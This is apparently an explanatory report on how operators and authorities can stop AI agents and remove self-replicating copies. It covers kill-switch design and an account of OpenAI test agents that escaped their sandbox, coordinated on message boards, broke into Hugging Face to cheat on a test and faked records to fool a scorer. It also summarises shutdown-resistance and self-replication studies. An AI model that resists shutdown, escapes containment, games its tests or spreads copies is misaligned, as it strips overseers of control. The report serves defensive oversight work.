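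The advice also sets out four levels of network restriction, summarised in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). At level 1 the agent has unrestricted internet access, and at level 2 it can reach only approved destinations. At level 3 it can reach only the service that runs its model. At level 4 it has no outside access, and the model runs inside the same closed environment.

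These levels rank how little an agent can reach, which differs slightly from how easy it is to stop. At level 3, blocking one connection both isolates the agent and halts it. At level 4 there is no outside link to cut, so staff have to stop something inside the closed environment or switch off the machine. Switching off a machine used only by the agent, the highest level on a similar scale that the NCSC proposes for computers, causes little disruption, but switching off a shared machine interrupts its other work. Keeping agents separate from the services that run their models gives staff a link they can cut, and the NCSC advises operators to do this where possible, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports.

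### Keeping the stop out of the system's reach

A stop must not depend on the system it is meant to stop. The wholesaler could easily break this rule by accident, by putting its emergency stop on a web page hosted on the agent's server or by letting the agent administer the network that is supposed to isolate it. To check a design, staff can list everything that has to work between the decision to stop the agent and the moment it stops, including the login, the connection and the program that receives the command. If the agent can change anything on the list, the stop depends on the agent.

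A stop message typed to the agent fails this check, and the model may not obey it. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, Palisade Research, 2025) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, despite instructions not to. Rates varied widely with the model and the wording of the instructions, and the models tested are now old, but an operator facing a misaligned system can't assume it will comply. The NCSC likewise tells operators not to rely on prompts alone, or on the safeguards built into a model.

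Sometimes the simplest way to stop a system from outside is through a control that another organisation runs. For example, if the bank pays only accounts that an employee has approved by phone, it won't pay an invoice from an unknown sender, whatever happens on the wholesaler's server.

NVIDIA (2026) has applied the same rule to hardware. Its Sentry software, launched on 28 September 2026, runs on BlueField-4, a processor that handles a computer's network traffic and is separate from the main processors, where the agents run. In NVIDIA's design, all traffic between the agents and their model must pass through BlueField-4, where Sentry can check each exchange against the operator's rules and block it. Sentry also examines the computer's memory from outside, which helps it detect tampering without relying on the agent's own reports. Even an agent that had taken over the main computer should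 therefore be unable to switch Sentry off.

NVIDIA says that its Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, but this speed helps only if problematic behaviour is detected. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, it is an open question whether Sentry can detect it reliably. Results from other monitors give some reason for doubt. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, half of the attacks escaped in all ten tests and only eight were caught in all ten.

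The payment agent would be a hard case for Sentry. Its job is to contact the bank and pay invoices, so a rule about which services it may use would allow the bad payments along with the good ones. Sentry can also use AI models to look for changes in behaviour, but an agent that learned its fault in training may have behaved the same way since its first day, leaving no change to detect. Even with a perfect way to stop the agent, nobody would then use it until the clerk noticed the problem. Sentry also needs particular hardware, and it loses much of its benefit if the operator leaves open a second path to the model.

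### Systems that stop unless someone lets them continue

Most of these measures require somebody to send a signal to stop the system. A default-off design instead stops the system unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Credentials that expire after a set time are a mild version of this. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular told IT Brew that he recommends them so that agents do not run indefinitely.

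OpenAI has a similar rule for human responders. After its most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A person still has to carry out the pause, but Axios reports that OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

The most ambitious proposal would build default-off into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. An authority would periodically send each chip a new licence, and would stop a system by not renewing its chips' licences. The operator wouldn't have to find the agent's processes or credentials, because no program can run on a chip whose licence has expired.

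Such a stop can be slow. If a licence lasts for a time *T* and the authority renews it at intervals of *r*, a chip keeps working for between *T* − *r* and *T* after the authority decides to stop it. With seven-day licences renewed daily, the delay is six to seven days. Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but they would also make accidental shutdowns more likely. A chip can't distinguish a refusal to renew from a fault such as a broken connection, so it stops after the same delay in either case.

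CNAS says that versions of the technology already exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips included it. At least for NVIDIA's chips, the idea still seems to be a proposal. NVIDIA says, in a statement quoted by Wccftech, that its GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, have no feature that would let it or anyone else disable them remotely. Sentry is consistent with that statement because it runs on a separate processor and controls traffic without disabling the GPU.

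The wholesaler could build a faster version in software. A separate monitor would renew the payment agent's permission every few seconds, and the agent would halt if it went too long without a renewal. The limit could be five minutes or thirty. If the connection to the monitor failed for ten minutes twelve times a year and for two hours once a year, the five-minute limit would cause thirteen halts and the thirty-minute limit would cause one. If staff spent $3,000 on checking and restarting the agent after each halt, the yearly cost would be $39,000 with the five-minute limit and $3,000 with the thirty-minute limit.

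The extra $36,000 a year buys the wholesaler a quicker stop when everything else has failed. If all the agent's payments were bad, it could send about $21,000 in five minutes and $125,000 in thirty, so the shorter permission would save about $104,000 per incident. That is worth the money if such incidents happen more than about once every three years, though few companies could estimate that rate well.

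A lost signal is far more serious when many systems depend on it. If one server renews permission for agents at a thousand companies, its failure stops all the agents at once, and an attacker needs to disable only that server to stop them. Some systems are also dangerous to stop. A payment agent can stop for an afternoon, but an agent that controls cooling at a chemical plant needs a simple backup program that takes over when permission lapses.

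### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

An operator that doesn't know which of its systems share a fault can stop all of them. OpenAI came close to this in September 2026. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got past network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connected the pause to incidents over the summer instead.

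The pause was much broader than stopping one agent but narrower than cutting the power, since the models could still answer questions without using tools and their stored weights stayed in place. Stopping so much spares the operator from having to identify every faulty run first. Training and evaluation are also easier to interrupt than a service that other people rely on. OpenAI loses time and money when its research is delayed, but if a bank halted every payment system with a possible fault, its customers would bear much of the loss.

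OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It would judge for itself whether those safeguards were good enough, while under commercial pressure to decide that they were.

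## How the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own machines but could not shut them down. OpenAI had that ability all along but did not know until 20 July what the agents had done. It had tried to contain some of its agents in early July, before the break-in, but that attempt failed within days.

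### The first attempt

The agents got the software they needed from a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network. In May, agents began using this service as a message board to leave notes for one another, and they also found a way to reach the internet through it, neither of which OpenAI had intended.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it stopped working. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its staff found an administrator-level break-in, took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness that had allowed it. A rebuilt service was running by 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC). The rebuild also erased the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a side effect. The people leading the response did not know about the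 board or understand why it mattered.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 that day. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and by the end of that day they had two new message boards.

The repairs had worked against the routes they were designed to close. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But the staff had responded as they would to a human intruder, who struggles to continue once the stolen passwords stop working. In this case the tendency to look for ways around restrictions came from the model's training, and OpenAI went on to start tens of thousands of new agents, many of them running on the same model. The agent that started the busier of the two new boards worked out the idea for itself, without knowing that others had already started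 one that day.

The test also gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with a task it could not solve and days of computing time tended to keep searching for another way to score.

Treating a symptom can be worthwhile if it buys time to find the cause. Some people at OpenAI already knew part of the cause. In late May, one team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced a suspicious network scan to agents using the package service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. If the leaders of the July response had known all this, they could have kept the test closed, withheld the model, or given the agents no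 shared place to write.

They could also have tested the repaired environment on a few agents first, but a small trial could easily have missed the problem, because it takes only one agent to start a board. If one agent in a thousand would start one, a trial of 100 agents has about a 90% chance of including no such agent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The failed repair is some evidence for this, since closing one route left the agents just as inclined to find another.

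### How Hugging Face locked the agents out

The scale of what followed is known mainly from Wijk and colleagues at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found that the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model run with reduced safeguards for the test. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, partly because agents took instructions from one another.

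On Saturday 11 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, the machines behind its public service. They eventually ran code on 41 of these machines, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal systems. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by Schneier, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

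Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face says it also closed the weaknesses they had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Some of the agents had been working from a computing environment that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company, so Hugging Face had to ask Modal to shut them out of it. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response.

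The biggest drop in the attack came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, but Hugging Face did not cause it. By early that morning, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the agents, because they saw none discussing a time when many would run out of budget together, but they do not know what the process was. Nobody can therefore say how well Hugging Face would have coped with the attack at full strength.

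The agents that were still active did serious damage. They downloaded Hugging Face's source code at about 00:50 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after many others had stopped. A responder who judged the danger by the number of active agents would have relaxed too early.

Some of the remaining agents gave up rather easily when Hugging Face cut them off. One noticed that its credential had expired, thought about making a new one and decided to wait. Another thought the error message meant the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. A third decided to post on the message board that its credential was no longer valid.

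### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face had to know which credentials the agents had touched before it could replace every stolen one. It used AI to work this out from its log of the attack. It first tried leading commercial models, which required sending many real attack commands to their providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

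Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own hardware. This also kept the credentials mentioned in the log from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem weeks later while working at OpenAI's offices. Safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with their analysis until OpenAI let them use the model without its cybersecurity filters. They describe this access as crucial to their work.

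Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident. This is good advice, but it is easiest to follow for a company whose business is hosting AI models. A hospital under attack would probably have neither the hardware to run the model nor anyone who knew how to set it up. Hugging Face does not want providers to remove their safeguards, which also stop some attackers. Providers could approve defenders in advance and give them access to less restricted models, although a stolen defender account would be valuable to an attacker.

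The AI analysis was fast, but its accuracy is harder to judge. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later corrected its account of how long the campaign had lasted, what was in the datasets and which third parties were involved. It is unclear whether the AI caused any of these errors. Wijk and colleagues, who also relied heavily on AI analysis, caught one of their agents overlooking a large amount of data and another inventing differences between two datasets.

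When the AI lists stolen credentials, missing one is worse than wrongly including one. An intruder can keep using a credential the AI misses, whereas a wrong inclusion only means that staff replace a credential unnecessarily. Hugging Face was therefore wise to begin replacing more credentials than those it knew were affected, as a precaution.

### OpenAI's shutdown

Locking the agents out of Hugging Face did not stop them at OpenAI, where they broke further into the company's research systems between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only from the public announcement of 16 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

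OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the machines behind the package service. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring software, which an intruder could have tried to use against it.

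Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model. They found material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because any agent that found the material could use it.

In the early hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts. Later that day, OpenAI blocked the test from running anywhere in the company and initially cut all outbound network access for the research environment. It then removed the package service from that environment. OpenAI also found files that the agents had stored in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1 in its report. The files included the Hugging Face credentials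 that revealed OpenAI's part in the break-in. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

Ending the test did not remove the model that most of the agents ran on. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving that family of models was shut down and that its weights were locked away. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family, a saved checkpoint that had been receiving little traffic, so the report that the whole family was shut down had been wrong for six days.

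OpenAI does not report that this version did any harm. Overlooking it is still worrying, because the conditions were about as good as responders can expect. The model was on OpenAI's own machines, the whole company was involved and outside experts were helping. A rarely used version leaves few traces in network traffic, so staff have to work from a complete list of saved versions. Even with such a list, small error rates add up. If a model has 200 saved versions and staff have an independent 99% chance of dealing with each one correctly, the chance that they deal with all 200 correctly is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%.

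OpenAI moved the model's saved versions to restricted storage instead of deleting them, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. This keeps the evidence, but someone could still run the model again. By the time Wijk and colleagues investigated, OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not use the model.

This account of the shutdown comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its key findings, but Wijk and colleagues were not asked to judge the response. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, a period that ended before the company began its own shutdown.

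### The response and the six conditions

The two companies differed greatly in how well they met the six conditions for stopping a system from outside. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. At OpenAI, eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alarm that led to the shutdown. One likely reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking looked normal. OpenAI says the software it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI improved that software after the incident to better catch the kinds of behaviour seen in it. Staff also have to act on an alert, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff investigated one and let the test continue.

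Locating the agents took longer than necessary. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July but did not make the connection until they compared credentials on 20 July. Hugging Face then reported that an OpenAI server's name had come up in its investigation. If the companies had compared evidence on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped the agents two days before they read the 956 secrets.

No single company could reach everything the agents were using. Hugging Face controlled its own servers, Modal had to deal with the rented environment, and the stored files were on Organization 1's service. The companies' cooperation helped. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, but The Record reports that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. An operator that expected to be prosecuted might have been slower to admit that the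 agents were its own.

OpenAI took its first steps to stop the test five and a half hours after its alarm, which was too long when the agents could take over new machines in an afternoon. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt all tests of a given type across the company, and it also plans an automatic shutdown. Neither would have helped on 27 June unless a person or program had judged that the test should stop.

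OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, but the loss was easy to bear because no customers depended on the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the attacking agents ran on, did have customers, and OpenAI kept it available. The company had a reasonable argument for doing so. In tests after the incident, adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure. But the case does not show whether OpenAI would have switched off a popular product if that had been the only way to stop the attack.

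The weakest part of the response was confirming that repairs and shutdowns had worked. OpenAI reopened its tests after the first repair without realising that the problem remained, and it later reported that a family of models had been shut down when one version was still available. The records were not completely reliable either, as Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents' transcripts contained faked records of some actions. The cases they found were small experiments, and the agents said they were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. A system trying to mislead responders could fake records more carefully.

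The case offers little evidence about how to stop an AI that is trying to keep itself running, since nobody reported that these agents were doing so. OpenAI's report describes them copying data, code and credentials, but not the weights of the model they ran on, so ending their runs at OpenAI ended the agents. They had been on the internet for eleven days, with stolen credentials for cloud services. Agents with different aims and enough skill might have used that time to set up copies of their model on other companies' machines, where OpenAI could not have shut them down.

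## Removing copies that have spread to other people's machines

The operator's controls don't reach a copy on someone else's machine. But the copy has to find for itself the resources the operator used to provide, and responders can try to cut off each of them.

### What a copy needs to survive

A copy needs a model to make its decisions, hardware to run the model, money or stolen accounts to get that hardware, and a way to spread before someone removes it.

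An agent can copy its model's weights to a new machine, or it can copy only its instructions, notes and program and use a model that a company offers over the internet. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, is about the second kind. These agents fit on almost any computer, but the company that provides the model can close the account they use. An agent that carries its weights can't be cut off this way, but it needs far more storage and a powerful processor.

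*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Palisade Research, gives some idea of what it costs to run copies. The largest model copied in the study is about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end AI chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller models run on a single chip at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month, so a hundred copies of them would cost around $100,000 a month. An agent that rented the machines legitimately would have to earn that money and pass a cloud company's identity checks. An agent that uses a stolen account or breaks into a machine pays nothing, but the victim may notice the bill or the busy processor.

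An agent that can't spread lasts only until someone disables the one machine or account it depends on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a more durable kind, which treats every machine as disposable and passes its keys and memory to new copies. At the paper's highest level of independence, the agent also earns its own money and rewrites its own tools when conditions change.

### Whether current models can do it

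METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) introduced agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then built *RepliBench* to measure the abilities involved. Its 86 tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting up copies on new hardware, and keeping them running. The five models tested could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The paper concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication.

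One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but this score counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each one has about a 50% chance of solving the task. A rogue agent might not get ten tries at an identity check, since each failure gives the cloud company a reason to look more closely. The tests also cover each part of replication separately. UK AISI reasons that a model that fails some of them probably can't replicate by itself, but it does not claim that passing them all means a model can.

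Air and colleagues, citing UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, report that models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems had shown persistence (the ability to keep operating despite attempts to shut them down) only in certain laboratory settings, and that what they had shown was far from robust.

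Palisade's study, published in May, tested the whole sequence together. The researchers told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Neither has access to its own weights, so both copied a freely downloadable model from the Qwen family. A fairly small Qwen model copied itself in 33% of its runs. In a separate demonstration, the same model started in Canada and set up working copies in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help after the first instruction.

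The targets were easy, however. Each server had one deliberate weakness and no real defences, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack and supplied targets with suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network would give an intruder away. His second point is persuasive for an ordinary office, but a copy needs powerful chips, which are mostly in organisations that do AI work, where Air and colleagues note that large model transfers are routine.

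*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) tested a similar agent, which ran on a model small enough to fit on one chip, in an isolated virtual network. Individual agents often failed to break in, but the surviving copies kept returning to difficult machines until one copy broke in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) judged that current AI abilities were still insufficient for a loss of control, and treated the replication results as early evidence about particular abilities.

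Anthropic warned on 12 October 2026 that small models might be months away from spreading across poorly secured household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) could carry out the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. A larger model, GLM-5.2, completed it in simplified tests with some security measures removed. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Warns Smaller AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

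Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan article that quotes Anthropic's post, says Anthropic linked 15 television boxes to run one model, which produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, a 500-word answer takes about half an hour, which helps explain why Anthropic expects such a system to need days to double. GLM-5.2 was too big for the boxes, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each target. Switching off that server would presumably have stopped the spread.

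In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, called the paper interesting but said it had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but warned against reading it as a prediction.

The February judgement therefore still holds, since all the newer results also come from laboratories, and OpenAI's agents did not copy their weights in July. But copying has become fairly reliable when the target is poorly defended and has the right hardware. There is much less evidence about whether copies could last for weeks while people hunt them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests an agent against an automated process that periodically shuts down the agent's services, but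 that process is a much weaker opponent than a team of investigators.

### Tracing and removing copies

Suppose the freight company's agent has made 60 copies of itself. Forty run on machines it rented from three cloud companies with stolen payment cards, and fifteen run on servers it broke into at universities and small firms. The last five are somewhere else, and nobody knows about them.

Investigators start with the copies they know about, checking which internet addresses those copies contacted, which accounts they used and what they downloaded. An address usually leads to a network company or cloud provider, whose records may identify the customer. A copy may hide by routing its traffic through other machines, so each step can require another company's help. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also suggest identifying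 a system by watermarks, which are hidden patterns in its output. They warn that tracking down a rogue AI could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

Next, the freight company asks the three cloud providers to suspend the rented accounts. A provider can normally do this under its terms of service, without waiting for a court order. The provider should save each machine's memory and disk first, since they may reveal where other copies are. If all three respond promptly, 40 of the 60 copies could be shut down in an afternoon.

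Card companies can cancel the stolen cards at the same time. This works slowly, because machines the agent has already paid for keep running, but it also affects copies nobody has found. If two of the five missing copies depend on the same cards, they will lose their machines when the next bill is due.

The fifteen hacked servers take longer because each has a different owner, and the freight company can't lawfully break in to delete its own agent. Some owners will act as soon as someone calls them. When an owner doesn't answer or suspects a scam, police may seize the server with a court order, or network companies may block its traffic. Whoever cleans the server has to remove the copy and anything it left behind to get back in, and also fix the weakness that let it in, or another copy can return the same way. A program that spread between machines and did all this automatically would be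 faster, but people would then have a second self-spreading system to control.

People may still blame the freight company for damage these copies do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the copies' actions can still be attributed to the organisation that first deployed the agent, even though that organisation can no longer shut them down.

Gruetzemacher warns that the system may have left dormant copies on other devices, so somebody has to watch for new copies after the visible ones are gone. In the freight company's case, three copies are still running after the first week, and the responders do not know how many dormant ones exist.

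### Why one sweep is not enough

Let *b* be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, on average, and let *d* be the rate at which responders remove copies. If a copy survives for an average of two days, *d* is one half. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ exp((*b* − *d*)*t*).

The number of copies grows if *b* is larger than *d* and shrinks if *d* is larger. *Self-Sovereign Agent* likewise states that persistence becomes practical once an agent replicates faster than others can take it down.

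If copies double daily, *b* − *d* is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and responders remove 99% of them in one day of raids, then stop. The remaining 100 will grow back to 10,000 in ln(100)/ln(2), or about 6.6 days. Removing 99.9% would lengthen that to only about ten days, although finding the extra 90 copies might take more work than finding the first 9,000.

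Steady removal works better because it lowers the growth rate. The table starts with 10,000 copies that would double daily if nobody removed any.

| Average time before responders remove a copy | Result |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | Fewer than one copy left after about 7 days |
| 24 hours | Fewer than one copy left after about 30 days |
| 36 hours | Slow growth, doubling every 26 days |
| 48 hours | Growth, doubling every 3.6 days |

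Defenders break even if they remove half the copies about every 35 hours. Cutting that time from 36 hours to 24 therefore turns a slow loss into a win within a month. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If removing half the copies takes ten days, the population grows as long as it would double in under ten days without removals, so even the slow spread that Anthropic describes would outpace ordinary detection.

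A sweep is still useful if steady removal follows it. When only a few copies remain, responders may happen to remove each one before it reproduces. In the 48-hour case, a single remaining copy has a 72% chance of dying out along with all its descendants, even though copies multiply faster on average than responders remove them. With ten copies remaining, the chance that all of them and their descendants die out is only 4%.

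The model also helps responders decide whether to remove copies as soon as they find them or wait and remove many at once. Suppose 1,000 copies are doubling daily. If responders remove 90% now, 100 are left, and two days later there are 400. If they instead spend those two days coordinating with other companies, there are 4,000 copies, but a coordinated removal that eliminates 95% leaves only 200. Waiting leaves fewer copies in this example because the later removal is more thorough. However, thousands of copies keep running in the meantime, and if they do anything worse than spread, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit.

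In practice, *d* depends on how many people are available. If the copies double daily, a team that can clear 100 machines a day can keep up only if it starts before there are about 144 copies. Beyond that, the copies make more than 100 new ones a day, and the team falls further behind. The formula also leaves out stored copies, which don't reproduce until something starts them.

The scarcity of suitable hardware limits *b*. Suppose each copy can try 1,000 machines a day and break into one in every 100, but only one in 500 of the machines it breaks into has a powerful enough chip. Each copy will then make 0.02 new copies a day, and the population will take 35 days to double. If a smaller model could run on one in 20 of the compromised machines, *b* would be 0.5 and the population would double every 1.4 days, even though the agent would be no better at hacking. Growth also slows as the copies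 use up the suitable machines they can reach.

Palisade's public simulation shows how fast copies would spread without this limit. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the simulation produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, or one doubling about every 53 minutes if it began with a single copy. The simulation assumed an unlimited supply of machines as vulnerable as those in the tests, and the researchers call the result an upper limit.

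### What happened when people removed botnets

A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected and controls remotely. Authorities and companies have been removing botnets for years, with mixed results.

Conficker began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008 and infected millions of them. Each day the program calculated a new list of internet addresses, which infected machines checked for instructions. Microsoft, security firms and the organisations that manage internet addresses worked out the lists in advance and registered or blocked the addresses, mostly through voluntary cooperation and existing contracts. A later version raised the number of possible addresses from 250 a day to 50,000, so the work had to expand to more than a hundred internet registries.

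The effort made it much harder for Conficker's creators to use their botnet, but it did not clean the infected machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in 2015 that nearly a million computers were still infected six years later, though its creators had long since abandoned the botnet. National centres set up to help owners clean their machines had made no visible difference.

With Emotet, police went further and changed what was on the infected computers. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of several hundred servers behind this botnet, which had infected more than 1.6 million computers over the previous ten months. Each country's police used their own powers over servers on their territory. Police then used the botnet's update system to send infected machines a new file, which cut them off from the criminals and removed Emotet on 25 April. The file did not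 remove other malicious programs that Emotet had already installed. In November 2021, Emotet's operators began rebuilding it through another botnet.

The clean-up of PlugX, a spying program that the US Justice Department attributed to hackers backed by China, had a clearer legal basis. French police and the security company Sekoia had found that the program would delete itself if it received a particular command from its control server, and Sekoia controlled the internet address of one such server. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania and had the command sent to infected computers in the United States, which removed PlugX from about 4,258 of them. The FBI did not ask the owners beforehand, but notified them through their internet providers.

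Those warrants did not cover computers abroad. Sekoia had seen connections from about 2.5 million internet addresses in 170 countries over six months, though one computer can use several addresses. Each country had to decide whether to take part in the cleanup. Some versions of PlugX also spread on USB sticks, and a command sent over the internet can't reach a stick that isn't plugged in.

AI differs from Conficker in several ways, some of which help the defenders. Conficker could run unnoticed on an ordinary home computer, while today's more capable models need expensive chips that their owners want to use. An owner who loses several dollars' worth of computing time a day has a reason to look for the cause, and defenders have fewer machines to search. This advantage will shrink if models like those on Anthropic's television boxes become good enough to spread by themselves.

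Other differences favour the AI. The operations against Emotet and PlugX succeeded because the infected machines accepted commands from whoever controlled the right server. An AI system that makes its own decisions may have no such server and no delete command. Conficker stopped changing once its creators lost interest, whereas each copy of a capable agent might try something new when one route is blocked. Police can sometimes arrest a botnet's operators, as they did in Ukraine during the Emotet operation, but if an AI has spread by itself, there may be nobody whose arrest would stop it.

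### What governments would need beforehand

A government needs to know where suitable hardware is, because it can't search every building that might contain some. Barnett and colleagues list measures that authorities would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work, several of which would also help find and remove copies. They grade each measure by how ready the technology is. "High" means there are no technical obstacles, and "low" means there is no working prototype or important details are still undefined.

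Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors gets a high rating, as does inspecting data centres to check which chips they hold. Governments could start both now, and Barnett and colleagues think waiting would make international tracking harder. Chips that securely report their own location get a low rating. Controls on what an entire data centre can run get a high rating, but monitoring or restricting personal computers gets a low one. A register of chips would therefore help most with copies at large, declared sites, and much less with a copy on a home gaming computer.

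Other proposals are meant to slow the spread before responders arrive. Cloud companies, financial services and websites that offer online work could check more strictly who their customers are, or at least that they are human. Governments could pay people to find and fix weaknesses in important systems in advance, and could ask the public not to help a rogue AI. Strict identity checks would inconvenience many legitimate customers, and an AI agent with a willing human helper might still pass them.

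But these measures do not have to be perfect. Suppose each copy makes new copies at a rate of *b* = 0.5 a day and responders remove copies at a rate of *d* = 0.4 a day, so the population doubles about every week. If better identity checks and security repairs reduce copying by a quarter, *b* falls to 0.375 and the population instead halves about every four weeks. A list of emergency contacts at cloud companies could have a similar effect by raising *d*, and would cost very little.

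Keeping model weights secure would prevent some escapes. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for this as medium, meaning it still needs significant work. Securing weights would not help with models whose weights are already public, such as the Qwen models in Palisade's tests, because anyone can download them again after a clean-up. Limiting future releases of open-weight models is technically easy, but it would also keep them from defenders such as Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to investigate an intrusion into its systems.

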